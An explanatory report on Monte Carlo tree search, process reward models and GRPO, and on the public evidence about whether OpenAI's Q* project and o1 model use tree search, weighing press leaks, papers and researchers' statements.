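# Do frontier reasoning models use Monte Carlo tree search? The rumours about Q* and o1, and the reported failures of tree search

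## What are tree search, value models and reinforcement learning on chains of thought?

Reasoning models are language models that write out long intermediate working before they give an answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. People have disputed how such models acquire their ability since before o1's release. After press reports in November 2023 about a secret OpenAI project named Q\*, many observers believed that OpenAI had combined a language model with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind of search used to win at Go. OpenAI described o1 as a single model that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this simpler method had worked for it and that its results with tree search were disappointing. Judging these accounts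 requires some knowledge of both methods, and of a few procedures that need less computation but are also called search.

### How a language model writes, and what a chain of thought adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because each draw involves chance, running the model eight times on the same question can produce eight different answers. One complete attempt, from a given point in the text to the end, is called a rollout. The model that proposes the next piece of text is called the policy, a word that game programmers use for whatever proposes the next move.

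A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. An Understanding AI newsletter article published soon after the first reports, *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, gives the example of a puzzle in which apples pass among four people and the answer is ((5+6−3−3−1)/2+3+7)/3+4 = 8. A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this arithmetic in one step, and its training text probably never contained that calculation. If the model first writes 11, then 8, then 5, each step is a calculation that occurs thousands of times in the training text, and the model can use what it has written to keep track of its results.

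Tokens stay in the text once a model has written them, so a mistake in the third line remains in the text on which every later line depends. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives this as the main motive for search, because most uses of chain of thought follow a single path and leave little chance to recover from an early error. A tree search keeps several unfinished attempts open and uses results as they come in to decide which ones to develop further.

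### Monte Carlo tree search

In a search tree, each node represents a situation and each branch represents a move that leads to another situation. The top node, called the root, is the current situation. In Go, a node is a board position. For a language model, a node is usually the question plus the reasoning so far, and a branch is one more piece of reasoning.

Trees of this kind are far too large to explore in full. In Go, each position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. MCTS therefore builds only a small, lopsided part of the tree by repeating a cycle. *Learning to Play*, Plaat's (2026) textbook on game-playing programs, puts a typical search at 1,000 to 10,000 cycles of four stages each.

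*Selection* starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing a child at each node by a fixed rule, until it reaches a node with a continuation that the search has not tried. *Expansion* adds that continuation to the tree as a new node. *Simulation* plays from the new node to the end of the game and records who won. In the early programs these moves were random, hence "Monte Carlo". *Backpropagation* then adds one to the visit count of every node on the path back to the root and includes the result in each node's average value, so the next cycle starts with slightly better numbers. When time runs out, the program plays the move from the root with the most visits. Plaat explains that it doesn't choose the move with the best average because a few lucky simulations can produce a high average but not a high visit count.

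The selection rule should focus the search on branches that look good, but a branch may look bad only because its first simulation went badly. Plaat illustrates the problem with two slot machines. One pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, the other 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. After 50 plays on each, the first has probably paid something and the second probably nothing, yet the second pays twice as much per play on average.

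In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every node of the tree as a row of slot machines and applied a known rule for such machines at each one. They named the result UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. The search picks the child with the highest score, where

$$\text{score} = Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(\text{child})}}$$

Q is the child's average value so far, N is the number of visits, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The square-root term gives less-visited children a bonus, which shrinks with each visit to the child and grows slowly with visits to its siblings.

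For concreteness, take a parent with 10 visits and three children, and let c be 0.5.

| Child | Value Q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.06 |

The search tries C, the child with the lowest average, because a single visit is little evidence of its value. If the new simulation through C returns 0, C's average drops to 0.15 over two visits, its score falls to about 0.70, and the next cycle goes to B. If the simulation returns 1, C's average rises to 0.65 and the search goes straight back to it. With the constant c below about 0.33, the search would have chosen A in the first place.

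Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems of limited length, the chance of UCT choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. This is a long-run result, so it guarantees little about a search of a few hundred simulations. They also noted that UCT's counts and averages help only if the search keeps returning to the same states. If it rarely does, UCT performs about as well as sampling with no selection.

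The method has to be adapted for text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that there is no opponent, so the search looks for one good sequence of its own moves and needs a measure of success other than winning or losing. Designers also have to decide how much text counts as a move, since language has no equivalent of placing one stone. In some of the systems that Wei and colleagues cover in their 2026 survey, a node holds all the reasoning so far. In others it holds a single step, or a whole solution that each branch rewrites. Small steps give the search finer control but make the tree much bigger.

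### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go programs using MCTS with random simulations reached strong amateur level and then stalled. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, added two neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the networks as ways of shrinking the search tree in two directions.

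The policy network narrowed the tree by giving each legal move in a position a probability. The team first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy through reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. During the search, the network's probabilities were part of the selection bonus, so the search simulated moves rated plausible early and hopeless ones hardly at all. The copy trained only on human games worked better in the search than the stronger self-play copy. The team guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one.

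The value network made the tree shallower by estimating who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to play every game to the end. More generally, a value model is a learned model that estimates how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed. AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many games played out by the strong policy network, and it used 1/15,000 of the computation. The match version averaged the network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game, which worked better than using either alone.

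Even without search, AlphaGo's self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Search made AlphaGo much stronger still, and the full system won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, tied the two parts into a loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a single network with two outputs, a vector of move probabilities **p** and a value v, and started it from random play with no human games. At every move the program ran MCTS with the current network and recorded how the visits had spread over the possible moves, as a distribution **π**. At the end of the game it recorded the outcome z, which was 1, 0 or −1. Training then minimised

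$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing. The left part pulls the value estimate towards what actually happened. The right part pulls the move probabilities towards the distribution that the search arrived at. Since a search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first impression, so the network learns to reach at once what it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts from there. All of this hangs on the search really being better than the bare policy. In chess it was: AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of 100 games to it, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

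### Scoring and choosing answers

A finished game of Go has a winner. The nearest equivalent for text is an outcome reward, which is given only for the finished answer, for example 1 if a mathematical answer is correct and 0 if not. A program can assign this reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or, for code, by running tests. Where no such check exists, developers can train an outcome reward model to judge finished answers.

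A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of thought. It resembles a value model, and researchers do not always distinguish the two. Strictly, a PRM judges whether the step just written is sound, even if it leads nowhere, while a value model predicts whether the attempt will succeed from there. The practical difficulty with PRMs is getting the step labels. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI had people grade 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions for work published in May 2023, and found that checking every step gave better results than checking whole solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from DeepSeek, estimates that about 20% of those labels are wrong, even though the collection was carefully made. Researchers have since turned to producing step labels automatically, often with MCTS.

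Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. Some ways of using it need less computation than MCTS, with or without a scoring model. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times. Three attempts end in 12, which is correct, two end in 7, and the others end in 4, 9 and 15.

Majority vote returns the most common answer, here 12, even though most of the attempts were wrong. It needs no scoring model, but a program must be able to compare the answers, so it works for numbers and not for essays. The gains can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, and 86.7% with a vote over 16 attempts.

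Best-of-N uses a scoring model to rate N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. It can find a correct answer that only one attempt in eight reached, which a vote would miss, but it can also return a wrong answer that looks convincing. In OpenAI's early work on school mathematics, N was 100, and a small model with a small scorer did about as well as a model 30 times its size without a scorer.

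Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, say four, extends each in several ways, scores all the extensions and again keeps the best four. The scores may come from a PRM or from the language model's probabilities. This builds a kind of tree, but unlike MCTS, beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped and keeps no visit counts.

### Plain reinforcement learning with GRPO

Unlike these selection methods, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make attempts that earned a high reward more likely. In this report, "plain" reinforcement learning means training on whole sampled chains of thought with outcome rewards, without a search tree or step scores.

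The older standard algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward, then compares each attempt with that prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well on text, because it has to be accurate at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

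Take the eight attempts again. The usual outcome reward for GRPO, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it, is 1 if an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are three ones and five zeros. The advantage of answer i, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

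The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three positive and five negative advantages cancel exactly. (The result depends slightly on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Code that divides by n − 1 gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

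The update then raises the probability of every token in the three correct answers and lowers that of every token in the five wrong ones. To keep the model from changing too much, the method limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability and penalizes the model for differing from a reference copy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step.

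The formula gives all tokens of an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction, and the method relies on averaging over very many samples to compensate for this. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version of GRPO in which a PRM scored each step, which did somewhat better than outcome rewards on two mathematics benchmarks.

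The group also has to contain both right and wrong answers. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes for questions that are too easy or too hard. Near-unanimous groups can produce large advantages because their standard deviation is small, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If only one of the eight answers were correct, it would get an advantage of about +2.65.

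Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K samples but not the share of problems on which at least one of K samples was correct. *DeepSeekMath* interpreted this to mean that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding much basic ability. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards, and gave short answers, so the finding may not carry over to long chains of thought.

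### Four things that "search" can mean

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GRPO from MCTS because GRPO learns from groups of sampled answers without building a tree. The eight attempts above have only the question in common. People still say that models trained this way "search", and whether that is true depends on which of four things they mean.

Tree search, in the literal sense, builds an explicit tree while the model answers. A program outside the language model stores the branches and their scores, decides which branch to extend, and repeatedly calls the model to extend it. AlphaGo built such a tree at every move. Tree of Thoughts, a May 2023 method from researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, did so with a language model on number puzzles and creative writing. The program uses the scores for one answer and then discards them, and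 the model's weights don't change.

A developer can also build trees only during training, whereas AlphaZero used them in both training and play. The search finds good chains of thought, or estimates how promising each step was, and the developer trains the model on the results. Zhang and colleagues give each segment of reasoning an advantage equal to the value of its branch minus the average outcome for the question, whereas GRPO gives the entire answer a single advantage. The finished model may answer by writing a single chain, so someone who sees only that model cannot easily tell whether its training used trees.

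Many people use the word "search" for drawing independent samples and then choosing an answer by majority vote or with a scorer (best-of-N). These methods explore several solutions at the time of answering, but no attempt uses information from another, and the program makes its only decision after all of them have finished.

Finally, a model can backtrack within one chain of thought. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait" and began again from the first line. The model was still writing token by token, although the result looks like a search that abandons a branch. No outside program keeps branches, values or visit counts, and the failed attempt stays in the text, where it can inform whatever comes next. Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, removes the old branch from the model's view when it jumps to a new one. The Understanding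 AI article said that backtracking by adding more text "wouldn't scale well" and preferred to give the model something like a backspace key. Little more than a year later, DeepSeek was training R1-Zero on single answers of up to 65,536 tokens, without any way for the model to delete text.

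## What was reported about Q*, and why did people read tree search into it?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. On 22 November two news organisations published stories about a secret OpenAI project named Q\*, but gave few technical details. The idea that Q\* searched a tree came mostly from readers, who pieced it together from the name, published papers and remarks by well-known researchers.

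### What the press reported

The Information, a technology news site, reported a breakthrough that would let OpenAI develop far more powerful models. According to Understanding AI's account of the story, Q\* could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. The Information also described GPT-Zero, a project in which a team under Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, tried giving language models more time and computing power to answer. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*, the breakthrough had reportedly come months earlier and prompted Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike to set up a group working on safeguards for superintelligence.

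Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) made the most dramatic claims. Two unnamed people said that several staff researchers had written to the board before it dismissed the CEO, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its writers did not respond to requests for comment. One person said that Q\*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic, but Reuters could not verify this account.

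The grade-school claim was odd because it described nothing new. In a July 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, the OpenAI researcher Lightman (2023) put GPT-4's score on OpenAI's own set of grade-school problems at about 92% and called the set more or less solved. If the Reuters source was right, the excitement must have been about how the model got its answers, how small it was, or how fast it was improving, but it is unclear from the story which.

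Reuters' sources also said that the letter was one factor in Altman's dismissal. Later evidence suggests otherwise. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found, according to OpenAI, that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted Altman out, also said that the board had not been trying to slow the company's work. Former directors who testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Altman criticised Altman's honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

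Two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic that OpenAI had been working on Q* and had applied it to mathematics, but they doubted that it justified existential dread.

### Q\* becomes Strawberry

A second leak in July 2024 gave more detail. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), based on an internal document and unnamed sources, identified Strawberry as the project formerly known as Q\*. Two people described demonstrations in which Q\* answered science and mathematics questions beyond the commercial models of the time. The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do, such as plan ahead and browse the web to do research unaided, but not how it worked.

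One source said that Strawberry involved a special form of post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a huge body of general text, and that it resembled a 2022 Stanford technique called STaR, for "Self-Taught Reasoner". In STaR, a language model writes out reasoning for many questions whose answers are known. The developers keep the reasoning that led to the right answer, train the model on it and repeat the process with the improved model. STaR needs no tree or value model. Noah Goodman, one of its creators, told Reuters that models might in theory surpass human intelligence this way, but he had no knowledge of Strawberry.

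The names link Q\* to o1 fairly securely. *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, by Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati in The Information, gave the same lineage as Reuters. When o1 came out in September 2024, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) reported that OpenAI had called it Strawberry internally. But a project can keep its name while its method changes, so the lineage doesn't establish that OpenAI shipped whatever impressed people in 2023.

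Some people still believed that Q\* used search after the STaR comparison. That same month, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge repeated an earlier conclusion that Q\* combined language models with search, self-play and reinforcement learning, and presented the Strawberry news as confirmation of what Q\* was.

### The name

In reinforcement learning, Q is the usual letter for the value of taking an action in a given situation. The Q in the selection rule for MCTS is one example. A star conventionally marks the best achievable value, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

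$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the situation that follows. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning methods estimate this value by trial and error, and DeepMind used one in 2013 to play Atari games. For a mathematical problem where only the final answer is rewarded and there is no discounting, Q\* of a reasoning step would be the best chance of success still attainable after taking it.

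The star also suggested A\*, a classic algorithm for finding the cheapest path through a graph. A\* always extends the unfinished path with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g is the cost of reaching point n and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Joining the two ideas is easy enough: learn the estimate h with Q-learning and let A\* do the searching. A commenter on the forum post *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs* pointed out that a published algorithm did this already and was even called Q\* search.

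The name is weak evidence of MCTS. In its plain mathematical sense, Q\* is a value and involves no tree. If the name refers to A\*, that algorithm does search a tree, but it differs from MCTS and uses no rollouts or visit counts. Code names also need not describe anything. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, later said that "Strawberry" was a random word.

### OpenAI's papers on checking mathematics

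OpenAI's publications were a better guide. In 2021 the company released its grade-school problem set along with a best-of-N method for solving it, in which a scoring model called a verifier chose among 100 answers. The system scored 55%, compared with 60% for children aged nine to twelve who took the same test. Mark Chen, who was OpenAI's chief research officer by 2026, told Mint that the researchers had jumped up and down at the result. Their reaction makes the excitement over Q\*'s schoolroom arithmetic easier to believe.

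The May 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* moved to a harder set of competition-style problems and trained a process reward model on human judgements of single steps. Lightman's talk gives the comparison, with GPT-4 writing the solutions:

| How the system chose among many sampled solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78% |

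One reason for the gap, Lightman explained, is that an outcome reward model learns to give high scores to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In a smaller rerun of the experiment, the team used the process model to filter such cases out of the outcome model's training data, and the gap narrowed. Lightman thought the rest came from the extra information in step-by-step feedback, and that a lot more data might make up for it.

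Observers compared this work to one half of AlphaGo because a tree search needs a model that can score unfinished solutions to decide which branch to extend. Understanding AI drew the parallel directly, matching OpenAI's generator to AlphaGo's policy network and the verifier to its value network. But in OpenAI's published experiments, the system completed each solution before using the process model's step scores to pick one, which is best-of-N with a finer-grained scorer rather than tree search. The match is also inexact because the human labels recorded whether a step was sound, while AlphaGo's value network predicted who would win.

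The papers do show who was working on the problem. Lightman belonged to the MathGen team. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had merged its "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" teams into a group working on reasoning. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* confirms that Lightman was later on the o1 team. The papers were therefore relevant in both authorship and subject, but readers added the idea of tree search themselves.

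### Tree of Thoughts

The idea of tree search came from work outside OpenAI. Tree of Thoughts had its best-known result on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts.

A jump of that size persuaded many people that language models had reasoning ability which ordinary sampling left unused. Understanding AI illustrates this with a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables while keeping certain pairs apart. It filled three tables sensibly and then got stuck, because three of the remaining guests had to sit at separate tables and only two tables were left. No single step was wrong, so a step-by-step verifier would have flagged no error. To solve the puzzle, GPT-4 had to go back and try another arrangement.

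The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well, however. A solution takes only three arithmetic steps, each step has few sensible moves, and it is often obvious when the remaining numbers can't reach 24. Tree of Thoughts also used GPT-4 as it stood, through prompting, with no trained value model. On this puzzle it kept the few best partial solutions at each step, which is closer to beam search than to MCTS. The paper was good evidence that such a system was possible in late 2023, but no evidence that OpenAI had built one.

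### The people and what they said

OpenAI hired Noam Brown in 2023. He had built the first AI to play poker at a superhuman level and then, at Meta, a system for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. He said he planned to make the methods behind such programs "truly general", and argued that an answer 1,000 times slower and more costly to produce would be worth paying for if it were a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

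This was the strongest of the personal clues, and it was partly right, since Brown did work on o1 and o1 does spend more computation on its answers. But the argument about cost applies to any method that uses more computation when answering, so it fits a single chain of thought tens of thousands of tokens long as well as it fits tree search.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Q\* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning" and gave Brown's hiring as the reason. This added no evidence beyond the hiring itself, but it sounded like corroboration because LeCun was a former colleague of Brown's.

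Two other often-quoted statements came from Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Shane Legg said in October 2023 that really creative problem-solving requires search, citing AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Most experts first thought the move was a mistake. In Legg's account, AlphaGo had rated it unlikely but plausible, then found through search that it was very good. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, described the forthcoming Gemini model as combining strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with those of large language models. Both statements show that a leading laboratory considered the combination promising, but neither was about OpenAI. "AlphaGo-type" is also ambiguous, because AlphaGo used reinforcement learning as well as search. Sequoia Capital later described o1 as merging language models with AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning, which does not imply tree search.

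The guess that Q\* was MCTS appears in a Twitter thread quoted in *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*. AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, had shown that even brute-force sampling from a language model brings huge gains. According to the thread, the natural next step was to search the tree of possible tokens in a more principled way, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Many attempts do beat one, but this doesn't show whether tree search would beat the same number of independent attempts, or whether the computation would be better used in training.

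### Two hypotheses from November 2023

The most detailed reconstruction appeared two days after the leak, in *The Q\* hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023), by a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert had started with a vague merger of Q-learning and A\*, which Lambert called a tin-hat theory. The difficulty was working out what the program would search over. Lambert first guessed turns of a conversation, then settled on steps of reasoning.

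In the resulting proposal, a language model generates many different reasoning paths to an answer by branching, as in Tree of Thoughts. A process reward model scores every step. An AI labels the steps instead of human graders, which Lambert thought explained the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story. The developer then trains the language model on the scored steps with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of recorded attempts and generates no new ones during training.

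This hypothesis concerns trees used in training. The finished model could still answer by writing a single chain, and the proposal doesn't require visit counts or other parts of MCTS. The proposal also differs from plain reinforcement learning with GRPO because it relies on step scores and stored attempts. Lambert thought it was a smaller leap than people believed, and attributed the hyperbole to the hope of giving language models AlphaGo's two great strengths, self-play and looking ahead.

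Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, waited a few days and read the literature before making an educated guess that Q\* was an effort to combine large language models with AlphaGo-style search, ideally trained with reinforcement learning. He said he had no inside sources, and he doubted that Q\* was the crucial step to general intelligence or a threat to humanity.

Lee's article is most useful now for the two obstacles it identified. The first was that a language model would need an automatic way to check its solutions. AlphaGo could learn from playing itself because the rules of Go determine who has won, but as late as May 2023 OpenAI was still paying people to grade the steps in a model's solutions. The second was learning while working on a problem. A person at a whiteboard learns something from each failed idea, whereas AlphaGo's networks stayed fixed throughout a game.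 Lee suspected that a general reasoner would need a new architecture to learn this way.

Lee identified the right problem in the first point. The second point looks different in hindsight, now that models backtrack within one long chain of thought.

### What OpenAI's researchers have said since

Later accounts by the people involved give little detail about the method. In his undated post *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, together with Sutskever and Łukasz Kaiser, with driving the initial ideas that led to the reasoning breakthrough, but he does not describe those ideas.

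Pachocki and Sidor's background could be read as evidence for or against tree search. In the interview *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), both say that AlphaGo drew them to AI, and Pachocki was struck by its use of a neural network to guide a search. But in their first large project at OpenAI, they scaled up an existing reinforcement learning algorithm on the video game Dota 2 while colleagues developed new ones. They expected to learn from how it failed, but it kept working, and they spent two years scaling it further.

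Kaiser (2025) gives the fullest account in *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk at OpenAI's forum. Kaiser traces reasoning models back to a plot of results on the grade-school problem set, made between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Models at the time solved about 35% of the problems. The researchers extended the curve and found that a model would need hundreds of trillions of parameters to reach 60%, and the internet did not have enough text to train one. So they looked for a way to make models more powerful without simply adding layers.

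Their answer was to let the model write a chain of thought before answering. Ordinary training adjusts a network by tracking how small changes in its weights change its output, and this breaks down when the model has to pick discrete words along the way. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it only requires scoring the result. As Kaiser describes it, the model works on a problem, a known answer or a checking program determines whether it succeeded, and training reinforces what led to correct answers.

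None of these accounts of the project's origin mentions a search tree or a learned value model, which is evidence against the tree-search reading, but weaker evidence than a denial. Kaiser was simplifying for a general audience and describing how OpenAI trained its models in 2025, and an experimental system from 2023 could have contained parts that the company later dropped. The talk does explain why grade-school mathematics mattered so much inside OpenAI. Among the clues published before o1's release, the comparison with STaR that an unnamed source made to Reuters in July 2024 best matches Kaiser's description.

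## Does o1 search a tree when it answers, or was it trained with one?

The speculation about Q\* carried over to o1, and people on both sides often confused two questions. The first is whether a program outside the model grows a tree of partial solutions and picks among them when a user asks o1 something. The second is whether OpenAI grew such trees during training to produce or score the chains of thought that o1 learned from. There is fairly good public evidence that o1 answers without a tree, but the evidence about its training is much thinner.

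### What OpenAI published

The main document, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and describes the method in a few sentences. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use its chain of thought well, and o1 thereby learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one fails. The post doesn't mention a tree or step scores. The *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a safety report, gives even less detail. In the December version, OpenAI (2024) wrote only that it trained the o1 family "with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning", and that o1 can write a long chain of thought before it responds.

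Readers took more from two plots in the September post. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition with one answer per problem (pass@1). Accuracy rises with training compute in the left plot and with test-time compute in the right. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiply the computation by the same factor. The right plot became the main evidence cited for search, because it seemed to show that OpenAI could control how much computation o1 used on a problem.

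OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought. In one, o1-preview, the early version that users received, is given a coded string and its solution, "think step by step", and must decode a second string. It counts letters, considers anagrams, tries simple substitutions that fail, and then finds that each pair of letters averages to one letter of the answer. The failed ideas all stay in the text. The examples look like backtracking within one chain, but OpenAI chose them, so they may not be typical. For other chains, users see only a summary written by a model, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for this.

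The same post does report search in a loose sense, which is drawing many samples and choosing among them. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scorer picked from 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. It wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 using public test cases, its own test cases and a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when submissions were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

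### The first case for search at answer time

Lambert's Q\* hypothesis had involved branching paths and step scores. Soon after o1's release, he extended it to the finished model in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. In his account, a process reward model would score every step during training, and a separate reward would mark the final answer. The developer could restart a failed chain from its first bad step to get two similar attempts with different rewards. When answering, o1 would write several candidates for the next step, rate them, keep one and continue.

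This search is only one step deep. If a chain has 50 steps and o1 writes four candidates for each, it produces 200 steps and keeps 50. It never goes back to a rejected candidate. So even if Lambert had been right, o1 would not have been running MCTS.

Price was one of Lambert's reasons. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, in the same range as Anthropic's large model Claude 3 Opus. Lambert doubted that o1 was bigger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and guessed that the extra money paid for candidates the user never saw. The test-time plot was another reason, since varying the number of candidates would produce such a curve. Lambert also thought something had to be rating the steps, because the printed chains were too good at recovering from mistakes, while ordinary language models tended to stick with an error once they had made it.

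The price has a simpler explanation. Each new token requires computation over all the tokens before it, and a server must keep data on all of them in memory, so a long chain costs more per token than a short one. *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report* (2024), a set of notes on a report from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, gives this as the reason o1 cost six times as much per token as an earlier OpenAI model of the same size. OpenAI could also charge a higher margin because it was then selling the only product of its kind.

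Lambert saw some of the difficulties at the time. Charging by the token is awkward if each step also needs a varying number of calls to a scorer, and existing servers are built to generate text in order, without going back. To get around these problems, Lambert supposed that a single network both wrote the steps and scored them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, suggested a design closer to AlphaGo. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a system whose "moves" are chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on synthetic data would teach the system the value of different chains, the Q discussed in the previous section. When given a question, the system might refine those values with rollouts for that question before selecting a chain. The paper calls this speculation, and an earlier evaluation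 from the same group, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), cites a note by Kambhampati with "(pure) speculation" in its title.

The paper tested how well o1-preview plans. The model solved 97.8% of 600 puzzles about rearranging stacks of three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier language model. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. The group also made 100 puzzles impossible. The model recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote a full plan that could not work in 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that does use search, solved every solvable puzzle in the standard sets in about an eighth of a second each.

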